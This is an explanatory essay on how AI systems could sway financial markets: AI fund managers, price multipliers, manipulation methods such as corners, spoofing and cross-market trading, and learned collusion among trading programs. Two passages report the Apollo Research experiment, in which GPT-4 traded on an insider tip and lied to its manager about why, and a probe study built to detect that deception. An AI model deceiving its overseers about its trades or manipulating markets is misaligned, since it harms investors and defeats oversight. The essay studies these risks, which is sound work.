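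Those reports might not be honest. ECO describes an experiment that Lagarde mentioned, in which a model played a trader at a fictional investment firm. The model traded on inside information, knowing that management disapproved, and then hid its reason for the trade from its manager. This appears to be a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The model was GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models would do the same. But it shows that a client can't rely on an AI manager's account of why it made a trade.

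The best reply is that clients can leave. A large client with its own account usually owns the shares directly and can transfer them to a new manager without selling. In 2024 a Texas fund that supports public schools withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock because state officials objected to BlackRock's climate policies. In 2025 the Dutch pension fund PFZW withdrew about €14 billion, partly because it thought BlackRock was doing too little on climate. BlackRock left several climate groups during those years, so the threat of losing clients probably influenced it.

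But the two withdrawals together were less than 0.2% of BlackRock's assets, and the firm kept growing. Clients also can't always leave quickly. From late 2022 to early 2024, a large property fund run by the investment firm Blackstone limited how much its investors could take out each month, because it couldn't sell buildings fast enough at good prices. Changing managers also achieves little if the new manager uses the same AI.

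Clients are most likely to leave a manager when they see poor returns, which makes votes the hardest decisions for them to supervise. If an AI that manages an index fund votes for a bad merger, the fund loses money, but so does every other fund that tracks the index. A client who compares the managers will see almost identical returns, even if one has voted badly for years.

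## Moving share prices

An AI manager can also influence companies by trading their shares, because large trades move prices. But moving a price isn't worth anything in itself. An investor who buys shares at $10 and drives the price up to $12 has only a paper profit, because selling will drive the price down again. To gain, the investor has to find people who will buy at the higher price or use that price for something else while it lasts.

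When heavy buying raises a share price temporarily, the effect ends soon after the buying stops. A trader who buys heavily in the last ten minutes of the day can raise the closing price, and can profit even if it falls back the next morning by also holding a contract that pays out according to the closing price. To change which companies can afford to build factories, the price has to stay higher, because those decisions take years. That happens either because people expect larger profits or because someone has bought the shares and kept them.

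### How much money it takes to lift the market

Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, estimate that moving $1 from bonds into American shares raises the total value of those shares by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8. The ratio of the rise in value to the money moved is called the multiplier. In the traditional view, a purchase that carries no news about company profits should hardly move the stock market, because other investors would sell if shares became even slightly too expensive. Gabaix and Koijen argue that very few investors do this on a large scale, and they call their account the inelastic markets hypothesis.

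Much of the effect comes from funds with fixed rules. Suppose a group of funds owns every share in a market and must keep 80% of its money in shares and 20% in bonds. The funds have $80 billion in shares and $20 billion in bonds. Savers then move $1 billion into them from a fund that holds only bonds, and the mixed funds try to spend $800 million of it on shares. Nobody else has shares to sell, so they bid up the price. But a higher price increases the funds' total value, so the amount they must hold in shares rises too. The bidding stops when the shares are worth $84 billion, which is 80% of the funds' new total of $105 billion, with the other $21 billion in bonds. The market has gained $4 billion, five times what the funds tried to spend, although the companies' earnings haven't changed.

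If θ is the fraction that such funds must keep in shares, the multiplier is 1/(1 − θ), which is 5 when θ is 80% and 2 when θ is 50%. The multiplier also falls if some investors sell when shares look expensive. Hedge funds could do this, but Gabaix and Koijen found that they held less than 5% of the market and tended to sell in bad times, when their clients wanted money back. Broker-dealers, which trade for themselves and for customers, held less than 0.5%.

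Measuring the multiplier is difficult because good news can make investors buy and raise prices at the same time. Gabaix and Koijen therefore looked for purchases that had no such common cause. They took data on the holdings of different groups of American investors from 1993 to 2018 and removed the part of each group's buying that followed a common pattern. The remaining purchases had causes specific to particular investors, such as a change in one big pension fund's policy. These purchases would cancel out if all investors were small, but some investors are so large that theirs don't. The researchers could then weight the purchases by size and see how prices responded, a method they call granular instrumental variables. Repeating it with the holdings that large institutions report to the regulator also gave a multiplier of around 5.

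Most economists would have guessed a much lower number. Before releasing the paper, Gabaix and Koijen asked 192 people on Twitter and 102 connected with an online finance seminar how the market's value would change if a fund sold bonds to buy $1 billion of American shares. The median answer in both groups was that it wouldn't.

The multiplier for an individual company differs from that for the whole market. In most of the earlier studies that Gabaix and Koijen list, buying 1% of a company's shares raises the price by roughly 1%, because investors can easily switch to a similar company. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* predicts a higher multiplier for volatile shares and a lower one for shares that change hands often. An AI-directed actor would therefore move prices most per dollar by trading in volatile, thinly traded companies, which are usually small.

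### Moving $500 billion from bonds to shares

Suppose that savers follow a popular chatbot's advice and move $500 billion from bonds into shares around the world, and that the actor behind the chatbot already owns $1 trillion of shares:

| | Multiplier of 1 | Multiplier of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the value of all listed shares | $500 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| Rise as a share of $151.9 trillion | 0.33% | 1.65% |
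| Actor's gain on the shares it already owned | $3.3 billion | $16.5 billion |

Even with the higher multiplier, the market moves by no more than it does on many ordinary days, but this rise could last as long as savers kept their money in shares. If they moved it back, the same multiplier would work in reverse and erase the $2.5 trillion gain. The estimate of 5 comes from the American market, so it may not hold worldwide.

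### Why economists dispute the multiplier

Van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, argue that studies of this kind misread investors' behaviour. People buy a share partly for the price at which they can sell it later. If today's price rises by 1% and everyone expects it to stay 1% higher, the share costs more but will also sell for more, so investors have little reason to sell it now. A researcher who sees the price rise with almost no selling might conclude that investors don't care about prices.

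They give the example of a central bank that promises to keep a share 1% above its normal price for a year and then let it fall back over a week. Investors hold the share for most of the year, but in the last week they rush to sell before it loses 1%, and the central bank has to buy huge amounts to keep the fall gradual. In their model, a 1% rise that investors expect to last a year requires 98% less buying at the start than one they expect to last a week. A short push therefore takes far more money than a lasting one of the same size, at least when other traders know it will be short.

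A believable promise to buy shares later could raise their price before the buyer spends anything. Central banks can make such promises because they create money. An AI-directed fund would need enough cash and a reputation for doing what it announces, and it would have to keep the promise when traders tested it.

Other economists doubt that anyone can measure a stable multiplier. Haddad, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing* that comparing two similar shares is fairly easy, but measuring the response of the whole market requires several independent sources of change over time. Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann (2026) go further and argue that these measurements depend on the researcher's model of how investors think. In a discussion of *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, Chaudhry (2026) points to a series of studies in which buying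 1% of a company's shares raised the price by about 2%.

The critics have a strong case against using these numbers to judge how sensitive investors are to price, but a weaker one against the claim that large purchases move the market. Van Binsbergen and colleagues themselves calculate that a permanent purchase could plausibly have a multiplier of around 2 or more, even if funds had no rigid rules. A multiplier between 1 and 5 seems reasonable for money that stays invested, though 5 is probably much too high for a push that lasts a day.

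### What a higher share price changes

A company with a higher share price can raise money more cheaply. Suppose a company with 100 million shares wants to raise $1 billion for a factory. At $100 a share, it has to sell 10 million new shares, and its existing owners keep 91% of the company. At $50, it has to sell 20 million, and they keep 83%. An actor that kept the price low could make the factory unattractive to the owners without contacting the company.

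An actor would struggle to move a company's share price by refusing to hold its shares, because other investors can buy them. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that investors who avoid companies they consider harmful would need more than 80% of all investable wealth to change those companies' cost of capital by more than 1%. Their model assumes that other investors will readily buy the unwanted shares, so a boycott would have more effect in an inelastic market. But even an actor with a tenth of the world's shares would probably have more influence by voting than by selling. It would have the most influence over young private companies, which may have only two or three possible investors.

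Share prices also matter to people who have borrowed against their shares. Suppose a founder owns $10 billion of shares and has borrowed $4 billion against them, and the loan must not exceed half the shares' value. If the price falls by 30%, the shares are worth $7 billion and the limit is $3.5 billion. The founder has to repay at least $500 million, probably by selling shares, which lowers the price further. An actor that wanted the founder's stake could benefit from causing the fall.

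A company can also pay for a takeover with its own shares, so it can use a temporarily high share price to acquire assets that it keeps after the price falls. In January 2000, near the peak of the internet boom, AOL agreed to buy the media company Time Warner with its shares. AOL's shareholders received 55% of the combined company, although AOL's revenue was less than a quarter of Time Warner's. AOL's value soon collapsed, and the combined company reported a loss of almost $99 billion for 2002. But AOL's original shareholders, unless they had sold, still owned more than half of Time Warner's film studios, magazines and cable networks.

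Managers who hold stock options have a personal reason to watch the share price. A chief executive with options to buy a million shares at $100 makes $10 million if the price is $110 and $20 million if it is $120. If a large investor tends to buy after companies cut staff, executives may start cutting staff without being asked. The investor can influence companies in this way without using any votes or leaving a record of an instruction.

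Finally, people spend more when their shares are worth more. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) estimates that Americans spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. If the same were true worldwide, the $500 billion shift would add $16 billion a year to spending with a multiplier of 1 and $80 billion with a multiplier of 5. Even $80 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, so steering the economy this way would take a much larger flow.

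### Why buying and selling back rarely pays

A trader can't expect to profit from pushing a share's price up and then selling if the lasting part of a trade's impact on the price is proportional to the trade's size, and is the same for buying and selling at all times. Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl showed in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004) that this holds for any round trip, meaning a series of trades that ends with the same number of shares as it started.

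Suppose a share costs $10 and every 1,000 shares bought permanently raise the price by one cent. Buying 100,000 shares raises the price to $11, at an average cost of $10.50 per share. Selling them lowers it back to $10, also at an average of $10.50, so the trader makes nothing and still pays the fees. Splitting the order into smaller pieces doesn't help, because together they raise the price by the same amount.

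If small orders had a proportionally larger lasting impact than big ones, a trader could profit by buying in small orders and selling in one big one. Ten purchases of 10,000 shares might each raise the price by 20 cents, taking it from $10 to $12 at an average cost of about $11. If one sale of all 100,000 shares then lowered the price only to $11, the trader would receive about $11.50 a share and make about $50,000. Anyone could repeat this, so such a market wouldn't last long.

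The square-root law does not offer the same opportunity, even though large orders move the price less per share. The law applies to the whole order however the trader splits it, and the price later settles at about the buyer's average cost. The buyer is therefore roughly even on paper and loses money by selling.

Manipulation can still be profitable when other people misunderstand why someone is trading. Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale's *Stock-Price Manipulation* (1992) distinguishes three kinds of manipulation. A manipulator can change what a company is worth, for example by closing a factory after betting against the shares. It can spread false information. Or it can trade without doing either, and let others draw the wrong conclusion about its reasons.

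The last kind works only if investors think the manipulator may know something. Suppose that a share is worth $12 if a drug trial has gone well and $10 otherwise, and that 80% of large buyers know that it has gone well. When a large buyer appears, other investors will pay up to $11.60. A manipulator who knows nothing about the trial but bought at an average of $11 can sell to them at a profit. The manipulator has to sell before the results come out. Informed buyers must sometimes sell early too, or the sale would reveal that the manipulator knew nothing. If manipulators became common, investors would stop following large buyers and the profit would disappear.

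An AI with a long record of good predictions would be unusually well placed to move share prices, because thousands of people might copy its trades. Those copied trades would move a price much further than the AI's own money could. The AI could earn its reputation honestly for years and abuse it only a few times.

### Corners, squeezes and false orders

Some manipulators exploit traders who already have to buy, so they don't need to persuade anyone. A futures contract is an agreement to deliver something on a later date at a price fixed now. In a corner, a trader buys most of the available supply and also buys futures from people who don't yet have what they have promised to deliver. Suppose warehouses hold 1,000 tonnes of a metal, and the trader owns 900 and has contracts for another 500. The sellers can find at most 100 tonnes elsewhere, so they have to buy the other 400 from the trader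 at whatever price the trader sets. A squeeze works the same way, except that the trader exploits a shortage without controlling nearly all of the supply.

Shares can become scarce too. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less when it is time to return them. In October 2008 the carmaker Porsche revealed that it held shares and options covering about 74% of Volkswagen. The German state of Lower Saxony owned another 20%, which left fewer shares for sale than short sellers needed to return. Volkswagen's share price rose from about €210 to more than €1,000 in two trading days, briefly making the company the most valuable in the world.

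Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, were accused of the best-known attempt to corner a commodity, which ended badly for them. In 1979 they and a few partners bought enormous amounts of silver and silver futures, much of it with borrowed money. They often took delivery of the metal instead of settling in cash, which left less for everyone else. By most accounts, the group controlled more than 100 million ounces. Silver rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to almost $50 in January 1980.

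The exchanges then restricted new purchases, and high prices led people to sell silver that the Hunts hadn't counted on, including cutlery. On 27 March 1980 the price fell below $11. The brothers couldn't meet their brokers' demands for more cash, and a group of banks lent them $1.1 billion because the brokers might have failed with them. In 1988 a New York jury found that they had conspired to manipulate the market and ordered them to pay more than $130 million to a Peruvian minerals company. The American commodities regulator later fined each of them $10 million and banned them from trading.

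The Hunt brothers said they had bought silver to protect their wealth from inflation. The price of gold nearly quadrupled over the same period without their buying, so they probably didn't cause the whole rise in silver. But their billions in paper profits existed only while they kept buying, and they owned far too much silver to sell it near the quoted price. An AI that cornered a market would have the same problem. It could calculate the supply more carefully than the Hunts did, but it couldn't stop other people from adding to that supply, as they did when they melted down their silverware to sell.

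Spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of carrying them out, takes much less money. A trader who wants to buy at a lower price first places large sell orders. Other traders see these in the order book, expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. The spoofer then buys from them and cancels the sell orders, often within seconds. JPMorgan paid $920 million in 2020 to settle US charges that its traders had spoofed the markets for metals and government bonds. Computers are well suited to spoofing because it depends on speed and on predicting how other programs will react.

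### Jane Street and Indian options

A trader can accept a loss in one market if moving prices there brings a larger profit in another. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the American trading firm Jane Street of doing this, in its *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group*. The case concerned options on Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains value when it falls. On the day an option expires, even a small move in the index can greatly change the option's payout.

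According to SEBI, Jane Street began some expiry days by buying large amounts of bank shares and futures, which held up the index and made calls more expensive and puts cheaper. The firm then sold calls and bought puts on a much larger scale, so that it would gain if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures at a loss, but the index fell and the firm made more on its options. On 17 January 2024, SEBI's main example, the firm lost about ₹62 crore ($7 million) on shares and futures and made about ₹735 crore ($86 million) on options. SEBI also accused the firm of trading heavily near the close on other days to move the index level that determined its options' payout.

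*Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) counts 18 expiry days on which SEBI found that the firm had distorted Bank Nifty. From January 2023 to March 2025, Jane Street made ₹44,358 crore on index options in India and lost about ₹7,700 crore on shares and futures, according to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026). The net profit of ₹36,671 crore matches the $4.3 billion reported by Fortune (2025). SEBI called only ₹4,843 crore (about $570 million) of this profit unlawful.

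Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm denies manipulating the market. The firm has described the trades as ordinary arbitrage, which means buying something at a lower price in one market and selling something closely linked at a higher price in another. Honest arbitrageurs often lose in one market and gain in the other, so the firm's losses on shares don't prove manipulation. An essay published by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) argues that the case makes the distinction between aggressive arbitrage and manipulation less clear. SEBI's stronger evidence is the size of the trades. On the day SEBI uses as its main example, the firm's options position was about seven times as large as its purchases of shares and futures, which is hard to explain if the firm was only closing a gap between two prices.

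Jane Street also cites two reviews from 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, that reportedly found no evidence it had moved the index to profit from options. Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reports that the reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months in SEBI's order. The firm says SEBI opened another investigation after a complaint from a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates, and wants to know why.

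SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market. It lifted the ban on 21 July 2025, after the firm deposited the disputed money, according to The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*. The firm then appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal for more of the regulator's records, including details of who took the other side of its trades. SEBI argues that those details are irrelevant because it hasn't accused the firm of colluding with anyone. Tiwari (2026) reports in *Jane Street appeal* that the tribunal postponed its decision on the records on 21 October 2026. More than 15 months after SEBI's order, there is still no final ruling on whether the firm manipulated the market.

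Linked markets are the most promising place for an AI to manipulate prices, because Huberman and Stanzl's result doesn't cover them. The round trip in shares still loses money, but a contract in another market can cover the loss. Much smaller traders may already have used this method. In September 2026 SEBI accused two related Indian companies of using futures trades to distort the prices of less liquid shares and profit on their options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

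### Would an AI break the rules unasked?

An AI told only to make money might discover methods like these for itself. The best-known evidence concerns insider trading, or trading on important information that the public doesn't have. Unlike manipulation, insider trading tends to move the price towards the company's real value, but both are illegal, so traders have the same reason to hide them.

Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research ran the GPT-4 experiment that Christine Lagarde mentioned, and described it in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023). A manager told the model that its imaginary firm was in trouble and needed better results, and the model struggled to find good trades. Then a colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger.

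The AI made the trade in about three quarters of the runs. It usually gave its manager a different reason, such as market trends, and usually kept lying when asked directly whether it had known about the merger. Nobody had told it to deceive. With less pressure, it broke the rules less often but didn't stop. The researchers had built the situation to make cheating tempting, so three quarters isn't an estimate of how often an AI trader would cheat in ordinary work.

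*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Apollo Research, 2025) used the same scenario with a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to test whether a simple program could recognise deception from the model's internal activity. Across several tests, including this one, the program caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers when set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations. That would be useful to an owner who can inspect the model, but most clients of an AI manager couldn't inspect it.

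Both models are far weaker than the best systems of 2026. A newer model may be more honest, or it may behave well because it realises that it is in a test.

### Moving prices with news about AI

An AI company can move other companies' share prices without trading. In February 2026 Anthropic promoted its AI's ability to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. Shares in IBM, which earns money from COBOL systems, had their steepest one-day fall since 2000.

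Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, measured how the shares of 31 companies moved. Over three trading days centred on 24 February, shares in eight companies that maintain or modernise old systems fell by an average of 6.39% relative to a comparison group of seven software and infrastructure firms. Shares in sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems fell by 2.61%. After a March report by Anthropic on AI and jobs, shares in the financial companies fell by about 3%, while shares in the maintenance and modernisation companies hardly moved.

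Gong calls the study exploratory, and its results depend heavily on which days it includes. Without 23 February, when CNBC covered the story, the service companies fell by only 0.92%. Almost all of the reaction therefore happened on that day, when other news could also have affected these companies. How often a company mentioned old systems in its filings didn't reliably predict how far its shares fell.

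Still, someone who had bet $1 billion against the eight service companies beforehand would have made about $64 million relative to the comparison group. An AI-directed actor that both developed AI and traded shares would know about such announcements before anyone else and could choose when to make them. If the announcements were true, they would help investors value companies correctly, and regulators might find it hard to say what the actor had done wrong. If the actor exaggerated what its AI could do, it would be spreading false information in Allen and Gale's sense, but investors might need months to find out.

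### Would AI traders steady prices?

AI traders could make prices harder to move if they sold whenever shares became too expensive. *The Rise of Algorithmic Trading* (Gufler, 2024) tested this in a simulated market with one risky share, a safe bond and an ordinary investor modelled on the holdings of American institutions from 2000 to 2022. The study gave about 10% of that investor's money to an AI that had learned to trade by trial and error, then measured how strongly total demand for the share responded to its price.

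The AI responded more strongly to price changes than the ordinary investor did. While it held the share, total demand was up to 5% more sensitive to price in the more realistic version of the simulation. But when the price fell, the AI moved its money into the bond. The ordinary investor also became less responsive, and total demand was then about 3% less sensitive than it would have been without the AI. The same amount of selling would therefore have pushed the price down slightly further when the market was already falling.

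A 3% change is small. If it applied to the whole stock market, it would raise Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier from 5 to about 5.15. The simulation also had only one AI trader, which couldn't bet against the share, so it doesn't show what would happen if many AIs sold at once.

The rules that owners set for AI managers may matter more. An AI that has to keep 80% of its clients' money in shares would push up prices just as a human-run fund does in Gabaix and Koijen's model. An AI free to switch between shares and bonds could sell into a boom and buy in a crash, which hedge funds have been too small to do. That would steady prices and make it harder for anyone else to move the market, but it would also give the AI a great deal of influence over prices.

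## Separate AI systems that act alike

A thousand AI-run funds might sell the same shares on the same morning because one system directs them all, or because rival managers each bought the same software. The price could fall equally far either way, but what happens next depends on whether the funds share a goal.

One test is whether one fund would accept a loss so that another could gain. SEBI accused Jane Street of losing money on Indian bank shares to make much more on options. An AI that ran a share fund and an options fund for its own purposes could split the same strategy between them. If the two funds used the same AI for different clients, the share fund would have no reason to accept the loss.

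### Four ways of acting alike

Copies of one model that pursue a common goal are one actor, however many accounts they use. If 20 funds each hold 1.5% of a company and the copies that run them vote with the same goal, they have the influence of a single shareholder with 30%. Similar trades are a poor sign of common control, because rivals can make the same trade without coordinating, and a single actor might have some of its accounts buy while others sell to hide what it is doing.

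Funds that use the same model but have different owners can push a price down together or elect the same directors, because the same analysis leads each of them to the same decision. They are still separate actors, so they can't carry out a plan that helps some of them at the others' expense, and they bid against one another when they find the same bargain.

Copies of a model that manage money for different clients could become a single actor in two ways. The model's developer could change how every copy behaves with a single update, or training could have given the model a goal of its own, which every copy pursued regardless of its client's instructions. No commercial model is known to have managed its clients' money this way, but clients would struggle to notice because each one sees only its own account.

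Financial firms already depend on a few suppliers for AI models. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, surveyed 196 firms in 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest AI model suppliers accounted for 54% of the firms' relationships with such suppliers. That percentage doesn't measure spending, and few of those models are used for trading.

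Funds that buy AI models from different suppliers may still act much alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Funds using different models trained on similar data can therefore overlook the same risk and all be surprised by it on the same day. But the models have no way to act on a shared plan, and no single update would change them all.

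Trading programs can also learn to collude without any agreement or communication. They can compete less with one another, which keeps their profits above the competitive level and gives other investors worse prices. But each program still trades only for its owner's profit, so they wouldn't act together to close a factory or replace a board unless every owner profited.

### How a little similarity adds up

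Funds don't have to be very alike to move a market together. Suppose that 1,000 funds trade a share, and that each fund's daily trade has a standard deviation of $10 million, with purchases as likely as sales. If the funds decide independently, most of their trades cancel out. If every pair of funds has the correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated trades and 1 for identical ones, the standard deviation of their combined trade is:

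combined trade = s × √(n + n × (n − 1) × ρ)

Here s is the standard deviation of one fund's trade and n is the number of funds.

| Correlation between any two funds | Typical size of the combined trade |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.3 billion |
| 0.01 | $1.0 billion |
| 0.1 | $3.2 billion |
| 0.5 | $7.1 billion |
| 1 | $10 billion |

A correlation of only 0.1 between the funds' trades makes their combined trade ten times as large as it would be if the funds were independent. Going from 0.1 to identical trades only triples it. Replacing one shared model with several similar ones might therefore help much less than it seems to.

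Something like this happened in August 2007, without modern AI. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* reconstructs the episode by simulating a simple version of a strategy that many computer-driven hedge funds used. The strategy bought shares that had recently done badly and bet against those that had done well. It lost 6.85% in three days and gained 5.92% on the fourth, although the American stock market ended the week slightly higher. Khandani and Lo attribute the losses to one large fund selling its holdings in a hurry, which hurt every fund with similar holdings and forced some of those to sell too. By acting alike, the rival funds mostly damaged one another.

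### How trading programs could learn to collude

The best-known study of collusion between AI traders is *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). It extends Kyle's model, in which an insider hides its orders among those of noise traders, by having two or more insiders trade in the same market over many rounds. In each round, they trade a short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, whose final value they all know exactly.

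The model also includes investors who ignore news about the asset. They buy more when its price is below its usual value and less when it is above, as some pension funds and chart-following amateurs do. The market maker wants to avoid building up a large position and to keep the price close to the asset's real value. When there are many investors who ignore news, the price depends mostly on how many people want to buy. When there are few, it is close to the price in Kyle's original model, which reflects everything the market maker can infer from the orders.

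The earlier example of Kyle's model shows what insiders have to gain from colluding. A single insider made $500,000 by buying 100,000 units of an asset that was priced at $100 but worth $110, with every 10,000 units raising the price by 50 cents. Two insiders could buy half of that each and share the profit, but each would be tempted to buy more:

| | Units bought | Average price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
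| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 50,000 each | $105.00 | $250,000 each |
| One holds back and the other cheats | 50,000 and 75,000 | $106.25 | $187,500 and $281,250 |
| Both compete | 66,667 each | $106.67 | $222,222 each |

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits rise from the competitive level towards the cartel level:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

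Δ is 0 with full competition and 1 with a perfect cartel. If the two insiders in the example made $240,000 each, Δ would be 0.64. The traders' behaviour counts as collusion only if each trader could also make a short-term gain at the others' expense, as the cheat does in the table.

The researchers worked out mathematically when rational insiders could collude, and then replaced them with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how much it expects to earn from each possible order in each situation. After every round it updates the entry for the order it placed:

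new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

In this formula, ρ is the weight the program gives future profits, and α is its forgetting rate, which sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The program usually places the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less and less often as it learns. The programs' only inputs were the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate, but their profits stayed above the competitive level across a range of market conditions.

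They did this in two ways. In quiet markets with many inattentive investors, they learned to punish cheating. Each program can see the price but not the others' orders. In the example, one cheat raises the average price from $105 to $106.25. If noise trading typically moves the price by 50 cents, a rise of $1.25 strongly suggests that someone has cheated. The programs then trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profit to the competitive level. The cheat gains $31,250 once and loses about $27,800 in every round of punishment, so two rounds make cheating unprofitable if the others always notice it. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described a similar strategy in 1984 for human-run firms that can see the market price but not one another's output.

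Punishment fails when noise typically moves the price by $5, because nobody can detect a change of $1.25. Dou and colleagues also prove that it fails when market makers set prices as they do in Kyle's model, even if there is little noise. Insiders there have to keep their orders small enough to hide among noise traders' orders, so the price reveals too little about whether any of them has cheated.

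In noisier or more efficient markets, the programs colluded because they underestimated the profit from large orders. Profit varies more on a large order than on a small one because an unlucky price affects every unit. If noise raises the price by $5, an order for 50,000 units earns $250,000 less and an order for 75,000 earns $375,000 less. After a few bad rounds, a program can rate large orders as unprofitable and stop placing them, so it gets no new results to correct its estimate. A lucky streak does less harm, since the program keeps placing the order and soon learns that it had overestimated the profit. Over time, the programs discard aggressive strategies that would have been profitable, and they all trade cautiously enough to earn more than they would by competing.

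The paper calls collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion through this learning bias "artificial stupidity". The bias grows when the programs forget faster. With α at 0.1, the last 22 results of an order make up about 90% of its estimate, so a short run of bad luck can badly distort it. With α at 0.01, about 229 results make up the same share.

More noise makes punishment less effective but strengthens the learning bias, so a regulator couldn't prevent both kinds of collusion by making markets quieter or noisier. Adding traders weakens both kinds, although the traders would also have more to gain from colluding. In the example, ten competing insiders would make about $165,000 in total, while a cartel would make $500,000. Both kinds of collusion make prices less accurate, which costs other investors money. With a cartel, the price in the example reaches only $105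 when the asset is worth $110, and the inattentive investors and noise traders on the other side of the trade lose the difference.

### Does it deserve the name, and would it happen?

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while according to the Wharton paper's own summary there is no agreement, communication or intent. He regards the result as ordinary market behaviour.

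He has a good point about the learning bias. A human fund manager who trades smaller for years after losing money on a large position behaves in much the same way, and nobody would call that collusion. His objection is weaker when applied to punishment, because retaliation holds many human cartels together and outsiders lose money whether or not anyone agreed to it. Such behaviour may still be legal, since competition law usually requires an agreement.

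A more damaging objection is that the programs were all the same. Lisa Cook (2025), in *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability*, a speech given as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, cites the economist Laura Veldkamp, who discussed an earlier version of the paper. On this view, traders have strong reasons to use different programs, because competing pays especially well when everyone else holds back. In the example, a trader that competes while the others hold back makes $31,250 more in that round, and it could do so by buying better software.

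Dou and colleagues required every program to use the same algorithm and settings, and say that this similarity helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. They also tried letting the programs choose how sophisticated their learning would be. The programs chose less advanced versions, even though any one of them could have earned more by upgrading alone. But engineers at a trading firm can see that their rivals trade timidly and decide to take advantage of it. Cook mentions one firm with 25,000 of the chips that AI developers use, which suggests that at least some traders want more than basic algorithms.

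Q-learning programs also need far more practice than a real market offers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had such programs set the prices of competing products. The programs typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on stable strategies, and companies would have entered and left a real market long before then. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but its rivals would have trained theirs in other simulations, and strategies learned against one set of opponents might not work against another.

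Still, software may have learned to collude outside finance. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of the stations appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from their pricing. The study makes learned collusion more believable in general, but it provides little evidence of how common it would be on a stock exchange, where anonymous orders are much harder to monitor than petrol prices on a large sign.

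### Language models as traders

Language models don't have to learn each market from scratch, so they might begin to collude much sooner than algorithms that do. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) by having GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulation. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. They seemed to keep prices high partly to avoid a price war. The experiment used a model that is now old and products with visible prices, so it's weak evidence about how models would trade shares.

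Two copies of the same model might also have an advantage that Dou and colleagues' programs lacked. Each could predict the other's behavior by considering what it would do itself, so both could trade less aggressively without either having to punish the other. This is only a conjecture about trading, but it is a reason to take collusion between copies more seriously than the objections to Q-learning would warrant.

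The evidence on herding is more encouraging. For *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of people. In these experiments, each trader gets a private hint about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little, sees what earlier traders did and then decides whether to buy or sell. People often ignore their own hint and follow the crowd. The models relied more on their hints than people do, which is why Cook cites the study as evidence that AI might make markets steadier. But Hansen and Lee could get the models to follow the crowd when that was rational by explicitly telling them to maximise profit.

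This experiment tests whether AIs imitate others, which is only one reason they might make the same trade. A thousand copies of a model that all read the same company report can reach the same conclusion without paying attention to one another. Traders in the experiment had different hints, but AI traders in a real market would get much of their information from the same filings and news, so ignoring the crowd would do little to make their trades differ.

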